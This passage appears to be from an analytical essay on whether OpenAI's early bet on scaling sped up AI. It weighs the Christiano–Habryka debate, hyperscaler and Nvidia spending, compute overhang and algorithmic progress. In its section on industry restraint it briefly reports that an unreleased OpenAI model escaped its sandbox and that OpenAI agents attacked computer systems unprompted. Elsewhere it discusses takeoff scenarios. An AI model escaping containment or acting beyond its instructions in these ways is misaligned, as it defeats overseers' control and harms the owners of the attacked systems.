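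Scaling without foreign chips would have been much harder. Of the 26 models that Ding and Xiao studied, only three had developers who explicitly said they trained without Nvidia's chips. PanGu-α ran on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors. Its developers advertised these as domestic, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them, and American rules stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in September 2020. Researchers did train a very large sparse model on a Chinese supercomputer with domestically made chips in 2022, though the chip technology was already dated. Even DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose efficient models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, trained them on Nvidia hardware.

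## How much ChatGPT and one company's choices moved the field

By late 2022 several companies had models as large as GPT-3, but few people outside the industry had talked to one. OpenAI changed that on 30 November, when it released ChatGPT as a free web page. The baseline without ChatGPT removes only that release, which was a separate decision from the early-scaling bet, since OpenAI could have trained large models without offering the public a chatbot. But much of the spending and competition that critics blame on the bet came after ChatGPT, so the case against OpenAI depends partly on how much of it ChatGPT itself caused.

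Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka publicly argued about that effect in January 2023. Christiano had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum for discussing the risks of AI. Neither was neutral, since Christiano was defending years of his own research and Habryka had been warning for about two years that such research would make language models easier to sell.

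### The $10 billion estimate

Christiano wrote that RLHF was not yet very important commercially. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, mainly by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited at least half of that effect to RLHF.

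Christiano thought the chat format and easy access mattered much more than RLHF, and that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have had nearly the same effect. In his view, ChatGPT caused a sensation because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and they would have noticed soon anyway, probably by the time GPT-4 came out. He accepted that someone could reasonably call the release very destructive, but he objected to treating the $10 billion as money that nobody would otherwise have spent. He preferred to ask how much spending ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long.

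He also thought that estimates like Habryka's could not all be true. Besides ChatGPT, investment in AI depended on OpenAI's existence, Google's early decision not to scale aggressively, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising success of transformers and the release of GPT-3. If each of these gets as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the effects add up to far more than the total variation in investment.

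Habryka replied by estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies like Google. He guessed that investment could easily differ by half from one year to another, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would therefore account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation. $10 billion was 8 to 20 per cent of that, which did not seem excessive to him for the most successful AI product so far.

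Christiano then found a flaw in his own objection. When independent causes combine, their variances add, and variance is the square of the typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes that each typically shift it by $10 billion could account for all of that variation, because 100 × 10² = 100². Habryka's figure could therefore be right even if many other things mattered just as much.

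The objection still has some merit because these causes were not independent. ChatGPT required GPT-3, which required OpenAI, which by then required Microsoft's money. When several causes are all necessary for a result, the "but for" test gives each full credit. If $10 billion of investment needed both ChatGPT and Microsoft's backing, the test credits $10 billion to each, or $20 billion in total, while Shapley values would credit $5 billion to each. Habryka himself guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's underlying model, to ChatGPT.

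### From dollars to weeks

Part of the disagreement turned out to be a misunderstanding. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Against a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano was happy to accept that. They still differed over how much sooner it would bring AGI:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
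| Extra investment | About $10 billion is plausible | About $10 billion |
| Effect of that money | 1 to 2 weeks if the increase lasts, under 1 week if it lasts a single year | 3 to 5 times that of average AI investment, because more of it aims directly at AGI |
| Other effects | Some further acceleration | A small chance of a very large effect on the race, and more investment attracted later |
| Total acceleration | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

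Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by Habryka's factor of 3 to 5, a guess he called hugely uncertain, gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate has to come from the race and later investment, which are the hardest parts to measure.

The total of $200 billion to $500 billion was also a guess. Another participant in the discussion thought it was much too high, because $50 billion at a single company would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment. They suggested about $50 billion for all the major companies together. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 20 per cent. If Christiano's conversion from investment to time stayed proportional, the acceleration would be 8 to 10 weeks, even without Habryka's other assumptions.

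GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have impressed the public just as much, ChatGPT brought the public's excitement forward by at most 15 weeks. It must have brought AGI forward by less, because much of the research and chip development was already under way. The upper end of Habryka's range would require ChatGPT to have had a more lasting effect, such as starting a race that GPT-4 would not have started.

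However, a better model alone might not have closed the gap. Developers could use GPT-3 from 2020, but most of the public still had no idea what it could do. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 to developers in the same way. Another company could have launched a popular chatbot, but Habryka doubted that many were ready. Apart from Anthropic, he knew of no capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system. When Microsoft's new Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening users in February 2023, he took it as a sign of what companies would have released without RLHF. This evidence was weak because outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and others replied that Microsoft might simply have trained it badly.

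Habryka worried about the number of companies in the race as well as its speed. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and expected regulation to be much harder once both were committed to AI. Another participant disagreed, arguing that big companies often favour rules that burden smaller rivals more, and that sudden advances might make the public want regulation. ChatGPT could therefore have shortened timelines but also made it easier to agree on a slowdown later.

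Christiano also guessed that between 2017 and 2020 he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a per cent. Over four years, 0.3 per cent is about four days, which matches his estimate that he had cut timelines by a few days. He also thought that slower spending early on would have led to faster growth later, cancelling part of any delay. If a hundred people each made as much difference as he did, and their effects simply added up, together they brought powerful AI forward by more than a year.

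### What happened after ChatGPT

Google had kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public out of caution, but on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, it announced a rival, Bard. In April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind. The timing supports Habryka's claim that ChatGPT set off a race. It also supports Christiano's view that the underlying ability already existed, since Google could hardly have built a large language model from nothing in ten weeks.

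Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the French company Mistral the same year. ChatGPT made it much easier for such companies to raise money, but it was not the only reason they existed. Musk had worried about Google's lead in AI since at least 2015, and Mistral's founders had worked on large language models before ChatGPT. Investors had also valued some language-model companies at more than $1 billion before anyone could judge ChatGPT's commercial success.

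The most striking change was in capital spending, which is what companies spend on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. The data graphics site Voronoi gives totals for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022 and 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* covers the same companies without Oracle for 2024 and 2025, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up those four companies' forecasts for 2026.

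| Year | Five companies, with Oracle | Four companies, without Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $162 billion | |
| 2024 | | $251 billion |
| 2025 | $448 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 (forecast in October) | | $720–740 billion |

Spending probably did not jump straight after ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts growth for the five companies at 70 per cent a year since early 2023. Working backwards from $448 billion in 2025 at that rate gives about $155 billion for 2023, slightly less than in 2022. Data centres take time to build. The totals also include ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses, so companies could move money into AI without spending more overall. An extra $10 billion for AI in 2023 could easily have gone unnoticed.

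The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so Habryka's $10 billion would cover about four days of that spending. Whether he badly underestimated ChatGPT's effect depends on how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

Christiano suggested measuring time instead of dollars. When spending grows by 70 per cent a year, starting that growth a week earlier raises the total for any later year by about 1 per cent, or $4.5 billion for 2025. ChatGPT therefore added about $18 billion in 2025 if it moved spending forward by four weeks, Christiano's highest figure, and about $67 billion if it moved spending forward by 16 weeks, Habryka's highest. These conversions are rough because both men were estimating the arrival of AGI, not the timing of investment. In both cases, spending would still have more than doubled between 2022 and 2025 without ChatGPT.

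The growth alone therefore cannot settle the argument, because both accounts predict a huge increase after 2022 and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. ChatGPT may also have made spending grow faster each year instead of just starting the growth earlier, in which case its effect would be far larger than either estimate. Company plans from the autumn of 2022 would be better evidence. If Google and Microsoft had approved large increases before 30 November, Christiano's view would look much stronger.

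The later spending also had other causes. Amazon told investors in October 2026 that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and it was building data centres to meet that demand. Customers' willingness to pay in 2026 probably depended more on what the models could do by then than on the excitement of early 2023. But Fitzgerald found that the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after such investment, had fallen by 70 per cent in a year. Companies that feared falling behind might spend this heavily before they were sure of a return, and Habryka would say that ChatGPT helped create that fear.

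### Anthropic's training delay in 2026

On 30 November 2026, exactly four years after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company delayed it to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (parameters). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

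The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though the group thought this estimate slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Most of the delay disappears because Anthropic stopped only one activity. Its researchers could still improve existing models through post-training, the later stages that include RLHF, and look for better methods to use once pretraining began. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) described the same weakness in a plan to cap how well pretrained models may predict text. Developers would accumulate improvements they were not allowed to use, and could catch up quickly if the cap ended. Larsen,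 Lifland and Westover still supported a cap because a temporary delay can be worthwhile even if faster progress follows.

A shorter wait can have more effect if it applies to every model. Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland estimated that if this continued throughout takeoff, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays build up because each model helps to develop the next, but they stay fairly small because researchers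 can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These calculations assume that the wait changes what a company does. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on post-training anyway. In that case, the baseline would have no November run and the true delay would be zero. Another reader pointed to Anthropic's other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that more than 100 technical staff moved. A move that large is hard to explain if the delay was only for show.

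Even two or three days might be valuable if takeoff has begun. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz proposed that time during takeoff is worth ten times as much as time before it. At that rate, two or three days during takeoff equal 20 to 30 days beforehand, close to the top of Christiano's range for ChatGPT. Amodei made a similar argument in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The argument is convenient for someone who was building models in 2023, and it overlooks what governments could have done with more time. But if he is right, the weeks lost because of ChatGPT were less valuable than they seem.

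### Why restraint may have mattered more in 2020

Few people believed in scaling in early 2020, and GPT-3 convinced many more. If OpenAI had decided not to train it, rivals would have had less evidence that scaling worked, as well as less competition. Cottier's evidence suggests that DeepMind would have needed about a year to produce a similar model, and DeepMind might have kept it secret for another year.

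By 2026 everyone in the industry knew that scaling worked, and the leading American companies were only a few months apart. Rivals had also committed enormous sums. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and judged that most AI computing power probably did not go to the frontier laboratories. If Anthropic uses fewer chips, other companies can rent the ones it gives up.

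The AI Futures Project's figure of 2 to 3 days is small mainly because Anthropic's own research continued, so it does not measure this replaceability. If Anthropic stopped all capabilities research, it would lose far more time, but the field as a whole would lose much less if a rival three months behind carried on.

One company's restraint can still have a large effect if others copy it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A month later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. This doesn't show that one company's pause caused another's. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, neither of which was OpenAI's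 example: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Anthropic's racing leads others to race, even if its example also leads them to take more care. Amodei partly agreed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

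In 2020 OpenAI could have held the field back by keeping quiet, because nobody else would have seen what a model like GPT-3 could do. A company that wants to slow the field in 2026 has to persuade others to slow down too. The first of the three steps in Amodei's September plan was to give outside evaluators access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, which Anthropic could do alone. The second requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and the third requires an understanding with authoritarian governments.

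## Whether the chips would have been built anyway

In the late rush, companies that had ignored large models for years would find plenty of idle computing power only if manufacturers had kept making suitable chips for other customers. Early scaling put spare capacity to use if manufacturers would have made those chips anyway for video games, science and ordinary cloud services. But if they made the chips mainly because AI companies were buying, early scaling helped create the overhang it was supposed to shrink.

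### Three meanings of "overhang"

Suppose that human-level AI first runs on 100,000 chips. Its owners could increase the number of copies tenfold in any of these ways:

- **Idle chips.** Another 900,000 suitable chips already exist and do little or no AI work. The owners could start using them within days.
- **Spending headroom.** There are no spare chips, but investors who have seen the AI will now pay for ten times as many. The owners have to wait for suppliers.
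- **Room for better algorithms.** The AI helps researchers find methods that do the same work on a tenth of the chips, so the new copies need no new hardware.

Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023 that short timelines would reduce the overhang, but he did not say which kind of overhang he meant. One commenter on LessWrong could not see how this could be true, because if AGI came within a few years, companies would still be far from the most they could spend on it, and the overhang would be large. Another replied that Altman probably meant the overhang from better chips, which after a ten-year delay would have improved so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

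Both were right, because they were about different things. Short timelines leave less time for cheap chips to accumulate, but more room for spending to increase.

The first commenter later suggested that Altman might have meant the room for better algorithms, and thought short timelines would obviously reduce it. That seems doubtful, because an AGI built early would use cruder methods and have more to improve, whereas ten more years of human research would have found many of the improvements gradually. Short timelines do mean fewer chips to run each improvement on, which may be what the commenter had in mind.

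The same commenter pointed out that "ten-year timelines" can describe ten years of steady work or a ten-year halt followed by a quick success. Only the halt leaves AI far behind what the available chips allow. Altman's argument is therefore strongest when the baseline is a history like the late rush, and much weaker when the baseline is a field that moves more slowly.

### The condition for reducing idle chips

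Exogenous chips are those that manufacturers would have made without AI demand, and endogenous chips are those they made because of it. Let *E* be the number of exogenous chips, *N* the number of endogenous chips and *U* the number that AI companies use. If nobody scales, all *E* chips are available for a later rush. If companies do scale, the number left over is

*E* + *N* − *U*

This is smaller than *E* only if *U* is greater than *N*, so early scaling reduces the number of idle chips only if AI uses more chips than it causes manufacturers to make.

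Even this condition may be too easy to meet, because chips already in use can be reassigned. A company with a much better model can run it on the chips that served the old one, and can rent more from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had computing power equivalent to fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, out of a world total of 16 million. If chips can change hands and tasks this easily, the size of a possible jump depends on the total, *E* + *N*, which early scaling can only increase.

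An engineer who worked on AI chips objected in a forum discussion that hardware designed for today's networks might be unable to run a very different kind of AI, which would make existing general-purpose chips more dangerous than specialized ones. The objection has some force if AGI needs a completely new algorithm, but very little if it develops from current language models.

### Chips for games, science and cryptocurrency

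Nvidia's accounts roughly show how much demand there was for its chips apart from large-scale AI. The earlier figures below come from *NVIDIA Releases Q4 FY2020 Earnings* (Smith, 2020), and the later ones from Nvidia (2026).

| Nvidia's sales | Year to January 2020 | Year to January 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | $3.0 billion | $193.7 billion | 65 times |
| Gaming | $5.5 billion | $16.0 billion | 2.9 times |
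| Professional graphics | $1.2 billion | $3.2 billion | 2.6 times |
| Cars | $0.7 billion | $2.3 billion | 3.3 times |
| Total | $10.9 billion | $215.9 billion | 20 times |

Shortly before GPT-3, gaming made up half of Nvidia's sales. Data-centre sales were $3.0 billion a year, up only 2 per cent from the year before, and some people feared that the market was saturated. Those sales included AI as well as scientific computing and cloud services, so science and cloud together brought in at most $3.0 billion a year.

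Cryptocurrency mining was an unreliable source of demand. A boom had ended, and distributors spent about the first half of that financial year trying to sell chips that miners no longer wanted. Nvidia's gaming sales fell by about $0.7 billion and its sales to computer makers by about $0.3 billion. Those falls suggest that mining was worth roughly a billion dollars a year, although they also reflect distributors using up old stock. Mining could not have supported a large chip industry into the mid-2020s, because Ethereum, the main currency mined with graphics chips, stopped using mining in September 2022.

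Gaming, professional graphics and automotive sales each roughly tripled over the six years. If data-centre sales had also tripled, they would have reached about $9 billion in the year to January 2026, less than 5 per cent of the actual figure.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. AI companies compete with makers of gaming chips for factory capacity, so gamers might have bought more chips without that competition. On the other hand, Nvidia now advertises its gaming chips partly for running language models at home, and the $3.0 billion starting point already included chips for the AI of 2019. But for even half of the actual data-centre sales to have happened without AI scaling, other demand would have had to grow 32-fold, and none of Nvidia's other businesses grew anywhere near that much.

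### Chips made because of AI

In the quarter that ended in October 2026, data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in sales. That was 36 times its data-centre sales in the whole year before GPT-3. Its commitments to suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia is paying for future production because it expects AI customers to buy the output.

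Google's TPUs are an even clearer case, since Google designed them for AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, their supplier, Broadcom, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips that the main suppliers had ever sold at just over 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that month that those chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

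Companies are also building power supplies and data centres for these chips, and nobody would have built the largest of these sites for video games. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data centre, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028.

Most of today's AI chips were therefore built because of AI scaling, but that does not make OpenAI responsible for all of them. Smith reported that Nvidia's data-centre sales reached a record $968 million in the last quarter before February 2020, as demand for AI hardware surged. The GPT-3 paper did not appear until May. If Google or DeepMind would have scaled a year or two later anyway, they would eventually have caused much of the same production, and OpenAI is responsible only for the difference between that schedule and the actual one.

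### Growth in chips and growth in spending

Another way to see how much of the expansion came from demand is to compare how fast chips improved with how fast training runs grew. Chips deliver more computing power per dollar each year, and a company that waits can benefit from this without any extra spending. Older estimates put the improvement at about 1.35 times a year and the growth of training compute at 4 times. Over six years, these rates give

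1.35⁶ ≈ 6 and 4⁶ = 4,096

Epoch AI's rates for November 2026 are higher:

| | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 11 times |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 15,625 times |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | 1,838 times |

Better chips account for a factor of 11, which leaves a factor of about 1,400. Developers achieved most of that by paying for more chips and using them for longer. (The separate cost estimate gives 1,838 rather than 1,400 because Epoch AI rounded all three rates.) On the older figures, the remaining factor is about 680, so most of the growth still came from spending.

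The rate of 1.49 describes only the years since 2023. Over a longer period, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. That averages to the same rate of 1.49 times a year over nine years.

Some of this improvement was a response to AI. Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research and development in the year to January 2026, far more than its total sales six years earlier. It could not have afforded that without AI customers, and few gamers would have paid 5.5 times the P100's price for a chip. The older rate of 1.35 may be a better guess for a world without large-scale AI, though even that comes from a period with some AI demand.

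### What a late rush would have had to work with

Suppose nobody scales until a late rush in early 2026, and data-centre sales have only tripled since 2020. With chips 6 to 11 times better per dollar, suppliers would be selling roughly 18 to 33 times as much computing power each quarter as in 2020.

Andy Jones estimated that GPT-3 needed about 1 per cent of a quarter's data-centre chips. In 2020, a full quarter's chips could therefore have trained a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute. In 2026, a quarter's chips could train one with 1,800 to 3,300 times GPT-3's compute. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. In the late rush, a company could buy enough chips to train a model with Grok 4's compute for around $2 billion, if it could persuade other customers to give up their orders.

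This supports the defenders more than the small share of exogenous chips suggests. The field took five years to get from GPT-3 to Grok 4, but in a late rush one determined company might cover the same increase in compute in about a year. It would still have to solve the engineering problems and find the data, but a shortage of chips would not stop it.

Critics argue that having more chips when AI reaches human level allows a larger jump, because more copies can run at once. One forum commenter supposed that a human-level AI might need 80 H100s. If so, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could have run 200,000 copies at once. With about 5 per cent as many chips, the number would have been around 10,000. By this measure, early scaling made the possible jump about 20 times larger.

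Which of these effects matters more depends on how much training compute dangerous AI requires. If a model of Grok 4's size or smaller could be dangerous with the right methods, a late rush could reach that level very suddenly. If dangerous AI needs a hundred times more compute, the rush would use up the chips that would have been built anyway long before it got there, and would then have to wait for factories to make more.

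The argument for the bet also depends on how long the delay would have been. In the discussion of Altman's chip plans, one defender imagined that people ignored AI for 20 years while the cost of computing halved every two or three. Computing would end up 256 times cheaper, so chips worth $7 trillion at the start would cost about $27 billion by the end. Over 20 years, even slow progress in chips that didn't depend on AI could produce a dangerous overhang. The argument is much weaker if the alternative was a delay of one or two years.

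### The charge that OpenAI contradicted itself

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, pointed out that a year earlier Altman had wanted AGI to come soon partly because chips were still scarce. Making them plentiful would bring AGI closer and speed up takeoff. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1 per cent of that would nearly double the world's annual spending on chip-making equipment.

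A harsher comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay argued that nobody can try to multiply investment in hardware and also insist on pushing ahead because of the risk of an overhang: "Or, well, you can, but we won't believe you." On LessWrong, another reader took the plan as a sign that Altman had thought of the overhang argument after deciding what to do.

In its 2023 statement, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased training compute. If they held to such an agreement while Altman's new factories kept producing chips, the world would accumulate the kind of overhang he had warned about.

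One forum commenter defended the plan by extending the overhang argument beyond chips. The commenter argued that if unused chips are dangerous, so are unbuilt factories, because an AGI could build them itself and suddenly gain power. It would therefore be safer to advance all technology at once. An opponent replied that bringing AGI closer cannot always slow takeoff. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, extremely powerful AI would exist tomorrow, and that would be the fastest takeoff imaginable. Takeoff can be slow only if something remains scarce, which in Altman's argument is chips. The defender then admitted to having perhaps got carried away.

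The chip engineer's better defence was that if every new chip goes straight into a working AI cluster, developers see the effects as they expand and can find problems along the way. A large but steadily growing supply would then be safer than a smaller one that suddenly becomes available. This is a good answer to the worry about idle chips, but it doesn't address the worry that a much better model could take over chips already in use.

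A plan from 2024 shows little about what OpenAI's leaders believed in 2020, but it is useful evidence about the supply of chips. Altman evidently thought demand from AI could justify an enormous number of new factories, so he did not regard that supply as fixed.

Other critics have made the same point without mentioning Altman. One forum poster asked people to stop appealing to compute overhang, since AI progress had "wildly accelerated chip manufacture". A commenter added that companies were even restarting nuclear power plants for their data centres. Another said that slowing down directly gains time and indirectly enlarges the overhang, so anyone who thinks the indirect effect is bigger should have to show it with figures.

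These criticisms apply more strongly to 2020 than to 2026. A halt in 2020 would have stopped manufacturers from making most of the chips. A limit on training runs in 2026 would leave existing chips in place and might let factories keep making more to run models. So the overhang argument supports including chip production in a future agreement more than it supports praising OpenAI for scaling when it did. Another reader of Hadshar and Lintz thought chip production might even be easier to control than training runs, because it depends on a fragile supply chain in which a few companies could slow everyone down.

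### Christiano's spending argument

Paul Christiano's version of the argument does not need any idle chips. In defending his work on RLHF, he wrote that anyone who succeeds in slowing scaling now should expect faster scaling later, "from a lower initial amount of spending". He considered it significantly better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. (Transformative AI is roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.)

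Christiano's reasoning depends on how much developers can still increase spending when transformative AI first appears. Suppose the most anyone could pay for a training run is $100 billion. If transformative AI first appears in a $1 billion run, developers can quickly try to spend 100 times as much on the next models, but only ten times as much if it first appears in a $10 billion run. Like Hadshar and Lintz, Christiano thought time at that stage was the most valuable for safety work, so he wanted progress to be slow then.

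Spending since 2020 fits the first part of this argument. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. These companies can still borrow, but they cannot increase their spending a hundredfold again. In a late rush, they would still have had most of that room to increase spending.

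Christiano, who made the strongest argument for using up headroom early, thought that such effects cancelled most of the benefit of slowing down, leaving a small benefit. In another comment, he wrote that faster progress had probably changed from good to harmful "sometime around GPT-3", which is about when OpenAI made its bet. He would have preferred GPT-3 to exist in 2010, because developers would then have reached large, expensive training runs earlier and had less room to scale quickly afterwards.

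### How quickly money becomes computing power

Room to increase spending makes takeoff fast only if developers can quickly turn money into computing power. In the first few months, a company with an obviously valuable model could do this without new factories, by renting chips from cloud providers and outbidding rivals for them.

After that it needs more chips, and the quickest way to get them is to use existing factories that make processors for phones and computers. Those factories would largely have been built without the bet on AI scaling, even if the AI chips themselves would not. The surge after ChatGPT gives an idea of how quickly chip supply can grow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A tenfold increase takes 15 months at the faster rate and two and a half years at the slower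 one.

Data centres and power come next. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build. Companies can build several at once, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but that took years of preparation and enormous budgets. New chip factories take longest. One participant in the discussion of Altman's plans assumed that a factory would produce its first chips five years after the money was invested, so a factory begun in February 2024 would start producing in 2029.

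Extra spending can also just raise prices. In May 2023, when demand far exceeded supply, Elon Musk said graphics chips were "considerably harder to get than drugs". Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the products, rose from 62 per cent in the year before GPT-3 to 71 per cent in the year to January 2026. A sudden rush of spending would probably push the margin higher still, and buyers would get less computing power for each dollar.

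These delays weaken Christiano's argument most in the history where chip sales stayed low, which is where it should be strongest. If data-centre sales were only $9 billion a year in early 2026, a $1 billion training run would already take a large part of the supply, because the developer has to buy chips that outlast the run and so cost more than the run itself. Investors might offer ten times more for the next model, but suppliers could not deliver ten times as many chips that year. Data-centre production would have to grow about 22-fold to reach its actual early-2026 level, which would take about 21 months at the 2023 growth rate and nearly three and a half years at the later rate.

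A late rush could therefore begin with a jump lasting months, as developers took over the exogenous chips, and continue with a few years of very fast construction. That is faster than the growth since 2020, and governments might find it hard to keep up, but it is much slower than a takeoff of days or weeks. A takeoff that fast would require either a large stock of chips already in place, which early scaling supplied, or much better algorithms, which developers can use on existing chips as soon as they have the code.

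## Whether algorithms would have improved without large training runs

Companies joining a late rush to scale could use better methods as well as idle chips. How much better those methods would be depends on what researchers would have discovered while models stayed near the size of GPT-2. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that achieve the same performance with less training compute. For example, a method that needs only a third of the compute is a threefold gain.

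Researchers might find better algorithms at the same pace regardless of how large the largest models are. If so, a pause in scaling would lead to a jump in capabilities when scaling resumed, because researchers would have accumulated good algorithms that nobody had tried on a large model. But large training runs might help researchers find new algorithms or make existing ones more useful. In that case, a pause in scaling would also slow algorithmic progress, and developers who rushed to scale later would have fewer untried improvements to use.

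### The estimate of 22,000 times

The best-known estimate is consistent with the idea that methods improve independently of large training runs. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a scaling law to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, allowing each parameter and each token of data to count for more every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. At that rate, a six-year pause from 2020 would allow nine halvings, or a gain of about 500 times.

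However, the equation makes methods depend only on the date, so it assumes that they improve independently of large training runs and cannot test whether they do. Ho and colleagues also warned that they had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and that some innovations may help only large models or only small ones.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to try to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced individual parts with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

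| Part of the model or training | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.87 times |
| Step that keeps numbers in a stable range | Before attention | After attention | 1.87 times |
| Way of marking each token's position | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44 times |
| Function applied inside each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 times |
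| Schedule for the size of adjustments | Cosine decay | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 times |

Even these small gains do not multiply together. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, while multiplying the separate results gives 3.43. They compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work even worse than it did in a Model T.

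They also tested the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time while carrying a memory forward and was the leading design for language models before the transformer. Replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer that included every innovation they tested gave a total gain of about 7.9 times at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts raised this to about 76 times, still far below 22,000.

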